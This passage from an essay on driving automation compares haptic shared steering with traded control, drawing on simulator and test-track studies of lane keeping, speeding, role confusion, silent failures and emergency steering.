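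De Winter interprets the same results differently. The guidance tested alone was deliberately weak, and Abbink himself says it keeps the lane relatively poorly when the driver lets go. A much stiffer version, which drivers could hardly override, did better than human drivers. The experiment therefore shows that a driver and weak guidance do better together than either does alone, but not that they would outperform good automation. The results Abbink presents also include no comparison with traded control.

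In another Delft experiment, reported in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017), 24 people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a lane 2.2 metres wide, with cones on both sides for almost 14 kilometres. They chose their own speed and tried not to hit the cones. On average, they were 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre without guidance and 7.4 centimetres with it. In an earlier simulator study on a wider road, by Petermeijer and colleagues (2015), guidance reduced the average from 23 centimetres to 14 or 16, depending on the type.

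The averages understate these gains, which De Winter calls modest. In the narrow lane, where the car had 20 centimetres to spare on each side, guidance cut the share of time the car spent outside the cones from 7.2 to 3.4 per cent, and the time it took to return from 3.2 to 1.7 seconds. Drivers also rated their workload at 33 out of 100 instead of 48.

Later designs have achieved more. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* describes a simulator experiment that varied how much torque the system contributed in upcoming curves. More support reduced opposing torques by up to 70 per cent and steering effort by up to 81 per cent, and drivers liked the system better. But this creates a difficulty for Abbink, because sharing control was meant to keep drivers busy with the steering, and a driver who makes as little as a fifth of the usual effort has less to do.

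De Winter objects to all these results because automation alone can keep to the centre of a lane more accurately than people can, so if accuracy were the goal, the driver would not need to be involved. Abbink agrees that accuracy is not the main goal. Abbink argues that the small gains give drivers a reason to use the system, and that the main benefit should come when the automation fails and the driver is already steering. Experiments with staged failures have tested this. Lane keeping is also weak evidence about role confusion. Melman and colleagues measured speed, accuracy, safety margins, workload and acceptance, and a driver can do well on all of these while misunderstanding what the system is for.

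### Faster driving

Melman and colleagues were mainly interested in whether drivers would use the guidance to go faster. Average speed rose from 105.7 kilometres per hour without guidance to 113.3 with it. Driving faster when helped is one of the six problems that Abbink blames on traded control, and here it appeared under shared control. He accepts that it still occurs, but thinks designers can anticipate it.

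The faster drivers still typically had more time before they would cross the edge of the lane than unassisted drivers had, so their speed used up only part of the added safety. But a faster driver has less time to respond to anything unexpected, and any crash is more severe. The experiment ended with a bend that the car could not take at more than about 125 kilometres per hour. Overall, drivers stayed in the lane there about equally well with and without guidance. The two who strayed furthest both had continuous guidance, and one of them had entered the bend at 135 kilometres per hour.

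The first of the team's two remedies was guidance that worked normally up to 125 kilometres per hour, then faded to nothing at 130. Drivers averaged 106.4, almost the same as without guidance, and kept nearly all the other benefits. Fourteen of the 24 never exceeded 125 in the measured drive, so for them the fading never began. Melman and colleagues think the remedy worked because the drivers knew about it. The experimenter had explained the system and had them feel the guidance disappear in a practice run. A car owner might never have that lesson. Because the car's authority changes with the situation, an owner who did not know about the fading could believe at 130 that the car was still helping her steer.

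The second remedy was guidance that acted only when the car was about to stray from the middle of the lane. Drivers averaged 108.3 kilometres per hour, not significantly faster than without guidance. But the system applied no torque 84 per cent of the time, so drivers lost the continuous feedback that is supposed to make roles clear. De Winter would rather leave the guidance unchanged and have the car limit its own speed.

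### Hands on the wheel, mind elsewhere

Abbink assumes that a driver who is physically engaged in steering stays mentally engaged too. Petermeijer, the third participant in the debate, finds this plausible but says there is little evidence for it. He suggests that after months of use, a driver might keep her hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

Some benefits that supporters report could make this worse. Abbink and colleagues note that in Griffiths and Gillespie's driving experiment, guidance improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29 per cent. A driver could use that spare attention to watch for hazards or to look at her phone. In the same line of research, drivers hit more obstacles with guidance than without it when the obstacles were on the automation's intended path.

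Researchers have studied shared steering as a way to help distracted drivers. In *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021) had 18 people make double lane changes in a simulator, both while attentive and while distracted. The participants steered alone, with guidance of fixed strength, and with guidance that adapted to the muscle activity in their forearms. The researchers write that earlier studies had indicated that guidance improves distracted drivers' performance. That is useful when a driver is going to be distracted anyway, but it is different from keeping her attentive. If guidance makes distraction less harmful, drivers may let themselves be distracted more, as Melman's drivers let themselves drive faster.

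This objection weakens the claim about attention more than the claim about roles. A distracted driver with her hands on the wheel may still know that steering is her job. If she looks up in time, she is also better able to act on that knowledge than a driver whose hands are in her lap.

### Petermeijer's proposal

Petermeijer thinks Abbink and de Winter disagree because they imagine different roads. De Winter is thinking of places where automation already works well or soon will, while Abbink is thinking of places where it will keep making mistakes for years. Petermeijer therefore proposes that the better arrangement depends on how complex the environment is and how much warning the driver can expect.

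Trading control is reasonable when the warning is long. The driver has time to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel, so mistakes should be uncommon. Mistakes are common when the warning is short, and it helps if the driver is already steering. Petermeijer considers trading suitable for the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz had announced, which drove on certain motorway sections at up to 60 kilometres per hour and could give ten seconds' notice. Nobody can know in advance how much notice a driver will get in a city, so Petermeijer concludes that city drivers should share control, or at least keep their hands near the wheel.

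He illustrates the idea with three curves of performance against complexity:

- Traded control does best on simple roads, but its performance falls quickly as complexity rises.
- Shared control is better than manual driving over a wide range, and better than traded control at moderate complexity.
- Manual driving suffers at both extremes, because drivers become drowsy on simple roads and overloaded in dense traffic.

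In the most complex places, such as city centres with mixed traffic, he expects that drivers would have to switch off even shared control.

These curves are hypothetical, as Petermeijer says. They combine some known results with reasoning, and he gives no scale for complexity, so nobody can use them to work out where sharing should replace trading on a given road. He expects the curve for traded control to extend to more complex roads as automation improves. But he also notes, from research on automation in general, that the better a system performs routinely, the worse the consequences tend to be when it fails.

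His proposal could also create new confusion. A car that traded control on the motorway and shared it in town would give its driver two roles, and she would have to know which one applied. Designers could use shared control to make the handover gradual, an approach van Dintel (2019) examined in *Highly Automated Driving*, but the driver would still have two sets of rules to learn.

### What driverless services change

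De Winter and colleagues published their debate in 2022, after holding it in front of students for ten years, and some of its premises are now out of date. Abbink said that driverless cars such as Waymo's worked in the less congested parts of some large cities, but that elsewhere they drove safely only because test drivers caught their mistakes. De Winter replied that companies were already deploying vehicles without steering wheels. Driverless taxi services have since grown considerably and now carry passengers through busy city streets, which supports de Winter's optimism about the technology. It also shows that complexity alone does not determine where automation can work, because these cars drive in the kind of traffic where Petermeijer expected people to take over completely.

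The success of driverless taxis is much weaker evidence about whether to share or trade control. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no driving role to be confused about. The operating company has replaced the driver, which meets Abbink's demand that someone else take responsibility for the automation before the driver stops steering. A taxi's success in a mapped service area also doesn't show what lane centering in a private car can do on an unfamiliar road. The owner of a Level 2 car still has to supervise it, so Abbink's argument for keeping her hands on the wheel still applies.

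## What happens when the automation fails without warning?

Abbink expects shared control to help mainly when the automation fails. The hardest failures to handle are silent ones, in which the automation stops working or steers wrongly and no light or sound alerts the driver. She has to notice the error by watching the road or feeling the wheel, and know that correcting it is her job.

### A car that steers towards a motorcyclist

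In the Delft simulator, George and colleagues exposed 24 drivers to silent failures with both shared and traded steering. Each driver wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car travelled at a constant 50 kilometres per hour along a country road with one lane in each direction, and drivers did not control the pedals. They repeatedly had to pull out into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic.

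The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance. In every automated run, this path led at one point into the side of a motorcyclist, as if the sensors had missed him, and the car would hit him unless the driver intervened. A second motorcyclist was in no danger. The researchers changed the endangered motorcyclist's position from run to run so that drivers could not learn where to intervene. Each driver did one manual run, then four with shared steering and four with traded steering in random order.

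The two versions responded differently when the driver resisted. Suppose she has pulled out to overtake, and the automation starts to steer back too early, towards a motorcyclist on her right. In the shared version, the motor keeps pushing the wheel to the right while she holds it to the left. In the traded version, the motor also pushes to the right at first, but it stops pushing once her torque exceeds 0.2 newton-metres, and she steers alone until she relaxes.

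This threshold is so low that a driver could cross it in either direction without meaning to. A slight tug on the wheel switches the automation's steering off. On a straight road, where the car needs little steering, she could switch it back on just by relaxing her arms. The motor starts to resume steering only after a second, in which a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres.

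Drivers reacted sooner when they shared the steering. The difference was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of reaction times across runs. They also stayed further from a collision. For each failure, the researchers calculated the shortest time in which the car and the motorcyclist would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction, and this was only 0.35 standard deviations longer with shared steering. Drivers' peak torque was 0.57 standard deviations lower.

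The large head start may have brought only a modest gain in safety because the shared motor kept pushing towards the motorcyclist after the driver reacted, whereas with traded steering it disengaged. Part of the head start may also come from how reactions were measured. With shared steering, the researchers counted a reaction from when the driver's torque clearly opposed the motor's, and with traded steering, from when the driver took authority from the motor. In either version, a driver already gripping the wheel when the motor began to turn it would have resisted, and so been counted as reacting, before she recognised any danger. Drivers probably gripped the wheel more when they were sharing, and one said that being disengaged from the wheel under traded control made them feel less responsible.

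This resistance helps, because the driver's arms slow the wrong turn while she works out what is happening. But it also means that a faster reaction doesn't prove she has a clearer idea of who is in charge.

### Conflict and feeling misunderstood

George and colleagues detected no difference in steering conflict between shared and traded control. They had expected less conflict with shared control because they thought it would be smoother. Critics of shared control would expect more, since under traded control the motor switches off when the driver opposes it. With 24 drivers, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. It also averaged conflict over whole runs of about 100 seconds, which could have hidden a brief difference during the failure.

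The researchers predicted fifteen links between what drivers did and how they rated the experience. The data confirmed only one, between conflict and feeling misunderstood by the car. With fifteen tests, a link could easily appear by chance, but this link was strong enough to pass a threshold fifteen times as strict as the usual one.

The car followed the same recorded path with the same settings whatever the driver did, so it did not understand anyone. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to make drivers feel understood through careful tuning, without building a system that adapts to them. That would make the car more pleasant to drive, but it could also create a false belief about roles. If the car's path has suited a driver all morning, she may come to think that it takes account of her intentions, and expect it to give a motorcyclist as much room as she would. The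 experiment did not test whether drivers draw this conclusion.

The researchers expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but those who reacted later did, which is a reason not to rely on how drivers feel. Complacency could explain this if drivers who feel in control stop watching closely. However, that doesn't fit the finding that drivers rated their control higher with shared steering and also reacted faster with it. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like control. If so, drivers could feel most in control in the runs where they came closest to hitting someone.

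### Who felt responsible?

After each automated run, drivers rated their agreement that they had felt responsible for the driving. The ratings were fairly high with both kinds of steering and did not differ reliably between them, so on average, sharing the wheel did not make drivers feel less responsible.

The exception is the driver who felt only partly responsible because the car could finish the manoeuvre alone. This comment closely matches the critics' fear, but George and colleagues do not link it to either version of the steering. It would apply to any car that can complete a manoeuvre alone while the driver can step in, including one with traded control.

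Other drivers said their sense of responsibility depended on the situation. It rose when they were overtaking and fell on straight, monotonous stretches or in light traffic. One felt more responsible because they did not trust an unfamiliar system, and another knew they were responsible even when not actively controlling the car. The effect of monotony is a concern because people use partial automation mostly on long, uneventful drives.

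High ratings may also reflect what participants learned before driving. The researchers told them that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely. George and colleagues think this was enough for drivers to accept responsibility. But a driver can sincerely agree that she is responsible and still misjudge whether the car will avoid a motorcyclist.

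The instructions also made the failures less surprising than they would be on the road. Drivers expected faults and met one in each of eight short runs, so they had much more reason to keep watching than an owner whose lane centering has worked for months. The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36, and many had little experience of automated cars. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers.

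The steering systems were also deliberately simple. The shared system could not adapt its path to the driver, and the traded system made no sound when control switched between driver and automation. Four drivers disliked having to readjust after abrupt takeovers, so a traded system with clearer transitions might have done better. Drivers could not brake, which many would do on a real road if their car moved towards a motorcyclist. The driver was always right and the automation always wrong, unlike in an emergency where the automation detects the danger first.

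### An older failure in a curve

A much smaller experiment with a more dramatic result has long been used as evidence for shared control. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulated car, based on the comparison with a horse, that people drove with a side stick. In the "loose rein" version, the automation did most of the driving by applying strong forces to the stick, but the driver had to add a little force in bends and to accelerate. In a fully automated version, the driver could let go of the stick.

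Ten people tried these versions on a winding road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a curve. All five people driving on a loose rein stayed on the road, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. All five using full automation left the road.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few people. If five of the ten would have left the road whichever version they were using, the chance that the researchers would have put all five in the fully automated group is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to pick five people out of ten. Still, Flemisch and colleagues called their data preliminary and had not yet analysed them statistically.

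Flemisch and colleagues also write that a warning sound accompanied the failure, although Abbink calls it silent in the debate that de Winter and colleagues published. In one way the warning strengthens the case against full automation, since all five drivers left the road despite it. But it weakens the experiment as evidence about role confusion, because the alarm alerted the drivers that something was wrong. More likely, they had too little time to look up, take hold of the stick and steer.

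Another result from the same simulator suggests that drivers might have been unready because automation let them turn their attention to other things. In runs with a visual search task on a separate screen, people completed about 35 searches under full automation, compared with fewer than 7 when they drove manually.

The experiment also compared two extremes. Under full automation, drivers had no part in the steering and were allowed to let go of the wheel. In a Level 2 car with traded control, the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to act. She should therefore do better than these five did, but how much better depends on whether she actually watches.

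Frustration was low overall but peaked in the loose-rein version. Flemisch and colleagues attribute the peak to one person who had specific problems with the automation's authority. That person may have been confused about their role, not knowing how much of the driving was theirs, or may only have found the stick too strong.

De Winter objects that such failures are rare. For the result to matter on the road, he argues, the sensors would have to fail completely at the worst possible moment, with a driver who did not know the system's limits or her own responsibilities. When this happens, investigators examine the case and engineers can correct the fault. His objection affects estimates of how many crashes shared control could prevent, which a simulator cannot settle. It does not affect the comparison between the two groups, because both faced the same failure.

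### A path too close to a parked car

Drivers also have to correct automation that works as designed but steers where they would not steer. Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) studied this milder problem in the test-track experiment with the parked car, where drivers preferred sharing the steering to taking over. According to de Winter and colleagues, both versions used the same control algorithm, so the preference cannot be due to a difference in the automation.

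Petermeijer still expects both versions to be annoying enough that some people might stop using them. The preference matters because it comes from a real car, where passing too close carries a physical risk that it lacks in a simulator, but it doesn't measure understanding. The study was still a manuscript in preparation when the debate appeared, and the debate's summary of it doesn't cover what drivers believed about their role.

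The most informative time to study would be just after the correction. Under traded control, a driver who has taken over is now steering alone and has to remember this after passing the parked car. Under shared control, her role is the same as before. If sharing makes roles clearer, as its defenders claim, drivers asked at that moment whether the car is still helping them steer should answer correctly more often under shared control.

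### Hitting an object in plain sight

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and Tivesten, 2018) found that drivers can also have their hands on the wheel, watch an obstacle come closer, and still leave the car to avoid it. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automation. Each supervised a specially equipped car on a test track near Gothenburg. For half an hour, the car followed another at up to 70 kilometres per hour and steered almost perfectly. Then the car ahead swerved and revealed a stationary object about 60 metres away, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The driver had about three seconds to steer or brake.

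In the first of three experiments, the car braked by itself. In the other two it did nothing, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object. They could have seen it more than ten seconds earlier, as the road curved. Victor and Tivesten say all 21 had their eyes on the object, although some in the third experiment glanced away in the last five seconds.

These drivers had received instructions. The 16 people in the second experiment had read a short manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise it, and five of them crashed. The 60 people in the third had received training, usually in a classroom, which covered the fact that the car did not detect objects on the road, but 16 of them still crashed.

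Half of the drivers in the third experiment also received reminders whenever they took their hands off the wheel. Nine of these 30 drivers crashed, seven of them with their hands on the wheel. Of the 30 drivers without reminders, seven crashed, none of them with their hands on the wheel. The difference in crashes could easily be due to chance, and the groups were too small to rule out that holding the wheel helps somewhat. But holding the wheel did not guarantee that a driver would use it.

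For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers and noted when each one first looked surprised, took hold of the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some never touched the wheel. Those who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not respond sooner than the others. The inflatable car, which was larger than the bag, surprised drivers earlier, but they did not steer earlier.

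The drivers' explanations suggest why. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. One driver who hit the rubbish bag told Victor and Tivesten that they "did not know that I should act on my own". Another had watched the car brake for the vehicle ahead throughout the drive, and wrongly assumed that it would also deal with an obstacle in its path.

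The drivers were mistaken about whose job it was to avoid the object, like the woman who waits for her lane centering to move away from a truck. This is role confusion in the strict sense. They knew the automation was on, so they were not confused about its mode, and no opposing torque misled them.

The car had never been able to detect rubbish bags, and the researchers had warned drivers about its limits, so the automation had not malfunctioned. Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish this kind of limitation, which the maker has declared, from a silent failure, in which a system does not work as intended. The two look the same to a driver who expects the car to steer around a bag, because the car keeps going in both cases.

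The second experiment also included a steering error halfway through the drive, when the car drifted slowly into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did not correct the drift, and the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. The track was empty, so some of them may have seen no danger or taken the drift for a deliberate lane change. Even after this, the drivers as a group did not distrust the car enough, since almost a third of the 16 hit the bag fifteen minutes later.

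### Trust, attention or a false belief?

Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. This fits the idea that a false belief caused the crashes. But the researchers asked about trust and expectations only after the event, which may have changed the answers. Drivers who crashed may have reported more trust to explain their behaviour, and those who had to swerve may have reported less because the car had just failed them. Asking drivers what they expected just before the event would have spoiled the surprise.

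Inattention may also have contributed. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a follow-up analysis by Tivesten and colleagues (2019) of where the same drivers looked during the half hour before the object appeared. The most common pattern among those who later crashed was looking at the road relatively little, which 70 per cent of them did. They were mostly looking ahead in the final seconds, so looking away cannot fully explain the crashes. But a driver who has watched the road less may understand the situation less well when it turns dangerous, and a driver who trusts the car more has less reason to watch, so the false belief and the inattention may have reinforced each other.

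The setting probably encouraged trust as well. The study's stated purpose was to evaluate people's experience of "autonomous driving", which is a confusing way to introduce a car that needs constant supervision. Two test leaders sat in the back, and one could take over the driving. Some drivers said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The 28 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many drivers would crash on a real road.

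### Holding the wheel is not the same as sharing the steering

These experiments tested what drivers expected of the car, and whether reminders and instructions could correct those expectations. No group truly shared the steering, and the researchers didn't vary any group's share of it. Pipkorn and colleagues describe control in supervised automation as "shared" at all times, but they use the word loosely. The car followed the road without any help, so a driver could rest her hands on the wheel for half an hour and contribute nothing. The seven crashes by drivers with their hands on the wheel are therefore not evidence that shared control failed.

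Even so, these findings seem to count against Abbink's theory that physical engagement keeps the driver mentally engaged. They give some support to Petermeijer's worry that drivers can have their hands on the wheel and their minds elsewhere, though these drivers were often paying attention to the road and were mistaken only about what the car would do. Abbink could reply that they were touching the wheel rather than steering with it, and that a driver who has to add her own torque in every bend is regularly reminded that the car does not do everything.

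That reply works better for weak guidance than for strong guidance. A driver whose guidance system does most of the steering in curves is in nearly the same position as the Volvo employees, even though she is technically sharing control. If half an hour of near-perfect steering convinced them that the car would keep them safe, half an hour of very strong guidance might convince her too. None of these studies tested this, but the comparison suggests that how much the driver contributes matters more than whether designers call the arrangement shared.

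Victor and Tivesten conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver leads and the automation assists. They recommend more research on shared control as a possible way to make the driver's leading role clear.

### Has anyone measured role confusion directly?

The experiments reasonably support the claim that drivers who keep steering handle a sudden steering error better than drivers who have handed the steering over. The advantage appeared in two simulators built almost twenty years apart, one with a wheel and one with a stick. Its size on the road is unknown, because one experiment had young drivers who expected faults and the other had five people in each group. The reason for the advantage is also unclear, because drivers whose hands are already on the control can act sooner whether or not they understand their role. Better performance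 therefore does not show that sharing control made the roles clearer.

George and colleagues came closest to comparing role confusion under the two arrangements. Drivers rated their understanding of the car's behaviour higher with shared steering, which counts against the critics. But the researchers had not planned to test this difference and present it only as a lead for future work. Drivers were also rating their own understanding, which could be wrong, so the Volvo employees who trusted their car completely might have given high ratings too.

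Victor and Tivesten compared what drivers expected the car to do with what it did, which George and colleagues did not do. They found that some drivers both held a false belief about roles and harmfully failed to act. However, they tested only one arrangement, in which the car did all the steering, so their result doesn't show whether sharing the steering makes the false belief more or less common.

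An experiment could combine the two methods. Drivers would spend half an hour with automation that worked well, some sharing the steering with it and others trading control back and forth, before an object appeared that the car could not detect. For some drivers, the researchers would freeze the simulator as the object came into view and ask who was going to avoid it. For the rest, they would let the event run and record who steered. If Abbink is right, drivers who shared the steering would be less likely than those who traded it to answer "the car", and less likely to hit the object. If his critics are right, drivers who shared the steering would more often be unsure or wrong, and some would hesitate even though their hands were already on the wheel.

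## What happens when driver and automation disagree in an emergency?

In the experiments with silent steering failures, the driver was right to overrule the automation. In an emergency, the automation may be right instead. The car's sensors may detect a pedestrian before the driver does, and a motor can turn the wheel sooner than she can. If she holds the wheel still out of surprise, she may prevent a manoeuvre that would have saved the pedestrian. The designer has to decide how hard the motor should push without knowing whether the driver or the automation will be right.

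### One second to avoid a pedestrian

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 48 people aged 20 to 30 drove a simulator at the University of Michigan. The car travelled at a constant 60 kilometres per hour, and the participants steered it themselves until a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came from the right and stopped in their lane. They had about one second to avoid it and could not brake. At that moment the automation switched on and steered left around the obstacle.

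The participants were in three groups of 16. Two groups had haptic shared control, with a motor about three times as stiff in one as in the other. In the third group, the computer disconnected the steering wheel from the front wheels during the manoeuvre. Drivers could feel the steering wheel turning and could turn it themselves, but their steering had no effect on the front wheels. De Winter counts this as traded control.

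Even the "weak" guidance pushed back with about 0.1 newton metres per degree, four times Zwaan's upper limit. The strong guidance pushed back with about 0.32.

The automation handled the first eight obstacles correctly for every driver but failed in the last run. For half of each group it stayed off when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half it steered into oncoming traffic when the lane ahead was clear. The table shows how many of these failures ended in a collision.

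| What the automation did | Weak guidance | Strong guidance | Full automation, wheel disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 29 of 128 (23%) | 6 of 128 (5%) | 0 of 128 |
| Did nothing | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Steered into oncoming traffic | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Drivers with weak guidance did worst when the automation was right and best when it was wrong. Both results were statistically reliable, but the differences in the middle row could be due to chance. The 8 out of 8 in the bottom right corner follows from the experiment's design, since those drivers had no way to stop the car. Drivers with strong guidance could in principle have stopped it, but they said that although they had recognised the failure, they found it hard to overpower the motor in time.

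Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues attribute the 29 collisions under weak guidance to drivers' tendency to resist any steering intervention in an emergency. That probably explains most of the collisions, but the motor may also have been too weak to avoid them by itself. The simulated wheel pulled back towards centre with a third of the stiffness of weak guidance. If a driver had let her hands go limp, the wheel would have settled at about 75 per cent of the angle the automation was aiming for, compared with 90 per cent under strong guidance. The controller would have made up some of the difference by increasing its target angle as the car departed from its planned path, but one second left little time for that.

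### Why more torque does not settle it

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center had already looked for an automatic steering push strong enough to avoid a collision but weak enough for a driver to overrule. *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, by Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, reports three attempts.

In the first, 40 people drove a simulator at 100 kilometres per hour when a vehicle suddenly appeared ahead, too close for braking to help. All ten drivers without assistance hit it. For the other 30, a motor turned the wheel with up to 9.9 newton metres, roughly what a 5-kilogram weight hung from the rim would exert. This was too weak to stop 18 of them from hitting the vehicle, because they steered against the motor or held the wheel firmly. Yet it was strong enough that 20 of the 30 failed to keep the car in its lane when the motor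 later steered towards oncoming traffic for no reason.

The second experiment took place on a test track, in a car whose computer could disconnect the steering wheel. With the wheel connected, all 15 drivers hit the virtual obstacle, as did all 15 who drove without assistance. They braked but did not steer. With the wheel disconnected for half a second, only one of 15 drivers hit it. In the false alarm, all 15 drivers with a connected wheel kept the car within their lane, while all 15 with a disconnected wheel failed to.

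Most drivers brake in such situations even when swerving would be better, according to *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2014), which also describes the test-track experiment. A driver who brakes hard and grips the wheel will hold the car straight whether or not the motor is steering correctly, so her grip prevents necessary swerves as well as needless ones. We can't infer much from either outcome about what she believed.

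In the third experiment, the driver's steering had no effect on the simulated car until she turned the wheel more than 22 degrees against the manoeuvre. Only 5 of 42 drivers hit the obstacle. But in the false alarm, drivers took about 0.7 seconds to regain control, and none of the 42 stayed in the lane. They ended up less than 2 metres to the side, compared with about 3 metres when there was an obstacle, so they could tell the false alarm from a real emergency, but not soon enough. Hesse and colleagues calculate that at this speed even a driver who reacts in half a second would have moved too far.

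### De Winter's calculation

In the published debate, de Winter uses the Michigan results to argue that automation should have full control of emergency steering. He imagines 1,000 emergencies in which the automation steers correctly 990 times and into oncoming traffic 10 times.

With weak guidance, drivers collided in 29 of 128 cases when the automation was correct and in 3 of 8 when it was harmful. At those rates, 990 correct manoeuvres would lead to about 224 collisions and the harmful ones to about 4, for a total of about 228. Strong guidance would lead to 55 collisions, 46 from correct manoeuvres and 9 from harmful ones. Full automation would lead to 10, all from harmful manoeuvres.

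The same calculation works for any reliability:

> collisions per emergency = r × c + (1 − r) × h

Here r is the share of cases in which the automation acts correctly, c is the collision rate in those cases, and h is the collision rate when the automation acts harmfully. For full automation, c is 0 and h is 1, so the formula reduces to 1 − r. For weak guidance, c is 0.227 and h is 0.375.

| Automation correct | Full automation | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
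|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 60% | 400 | 378 | 286 |

Setting the formulas for two arrangements equal gives the reliability at which they cause the same number of crashes. This is 73.4 per cent for full automation and weak guidance, 72.7 per cent for full automation and strong guidance, and 73.6 per cent for strong and weak guidance. The ranking therefore reverses within one percentage point. Full automation is best and weak guidance worst above about 74 per cent, and the opposite is true below about 73 per cent. Strong guidance is never best. De Winter also says full automation would still cause fewer crashes than haptic shared control if it were only 75 per cent reliable. He is right, but the difference at that point is 4 collisions in 1,000.

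Only eight drivers in each group experienced the harmful manoeuvre, so its collision rates are very rough. This hardly affects the comparison when the automation is correct 99 per cent of the time, because drivers with weak guidance would still have had 224 collisions from the correct manoeuvres even if they had avoided every collision with oncoming traffic. But it greatly affects the estimate of how often full automation must be correct to do better than weak guidance. If the true collision rate for weak guidance in the harmful manoeuvre were 0 in 8 instead of 3 in 8, full automation would need to be correct 82 per cent of the time, and if it were 6 in 8, only 52 per cent.

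De Winter also leaves out the cases in which the automation did nothing. If all the errors were failures to act, the totals at 99 per cent reliability would be about 8, 51 and 227, so his conclusion would still hold. But strong guidance would then be best at reliabilities between about 58 and 84 per cent. It would prevent most of the collisions that weak guidance allows, and when the automation did nothing, drivers with strong guidance did somewhat better than those with full automation, though that difference may be chance.

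### One error per hundred of what?

A bigger problem is that the harmful manoeuvres in the experiment happened outside emergencies, when the car swerved into oncoming traffic with nothing in its way. A system can make that mistake at any time during ordinary driving, which is far more common than emergencies. To use de Winter's formula, one has to count how many harmful swerves the system makes for each real emergency it resolves.

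Suppose, for illustration, that a driver meets an emergency of this kind once every 200,000 kilometres. Being "99 per cent reliable" then means no more than one harmful swerve in about 20 million kilometres. Full automation would lose its advantage over weak guidance if harmful swerves happened more often than about once every 550,000 kilometres, even if the system steered perfectly around every real obstacle. Hesse and colleagues had a similar worry, and concluded that systems like theirs would have to be extremely reliable because drivers could not control the false alarms.

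The calculation also compares three kinds of help with one another, but not with unaided driving. De Winter blames haptic shared control for the collisions that drivers had while the automation was steering correctly, but the Michigan experiment had no group that faced every obstacle unaided. In the German experiments, all 40 unaided drivers crashed. An easier test by Mulder and Abbink (2011), which *Buzz Buzz* summarises, gave drivers 1.4 seconds. They hit 21.2 per cent of obstacles when steering manually and 15.2 per cent with haptic shared control. In an emergency, weak guidance can therefore be much worse than full automation but still better than no help.

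Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the debate because they do things no driver can do. De Winter replies that excluding them protects the argument by removing the counterexample. The experiment gives de Winter some support, because it shows that the task was not beyond human ability. When the automation did nothing, 12 of the 24 drivers steered around the obstacle within about a second.

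A better reply for Abbink would be that the experiment did not test his recommendation, which is that driver and automation steer together all the time. In the experiment, drivers steered alone until a motor suddenly started steering too, and some in the strong-guidance group complained about this. A few cars in that group overshot the edge of the road, perhaps because the drivers resisted the motor at first and then stopped resisting once they saw the obstacle.

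### Drivers who would not let go

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), a companion experiment from the same laboratory, compared a sudden intervention with continuous sharing of control. Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle at 36 kilometres per hour past ten obstacles per run, with about four seconds to react. The automation detected two obstacles that the driver could not see and missed another two that the driver could see. The participants knew this.

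Participants drove under three arrangements. In one, which the researchers called Active Safety, the driver steered alone until the automation predicted a collision and forced the wheel to turn. In another, which they called Autopilot, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both steered throughout.

The arrangements differed most when the driver could not see the obstacle. Drivers hit 19 of 66 invisible obstacles under Active Safety, 4 of 66 under Autopilot and 3 of 66 under haptic shared control. The researchers observed that drivers under Active Safety were "oftentimes unwilling to let go of the steering wheel". De Winter and colleagues cite this as a risk of leaving the wheel connected during automatic emergency steering.

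But under haptic shared control, drivers also had both hands on a connected wheel, though with a weaker motor, and they hit far fewer invisible obstacles, so a connected wheel cannot be the whole explanation. More likely, drivers accepted a push when the system had been steering with them all along and resisted it when the system interrupted their own steering. That favours Abbink, at least when there are four seconds to spare. Over all 330 obstacles per arrangement, drivers hit 6 with haptic shared control, 10 with Autopilot and 22 with Active Safety, but these overall differences were not statistically reliable.

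Adding a second driver of any kind led to some collisions. People steering alone hit none of the obstacles they could see, and the automation alone hit none that it could detect. Together they hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both could perceive. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues compare the automation to a back-seat driver who causes mistakes by trying to help.

### Disagreement by instruction

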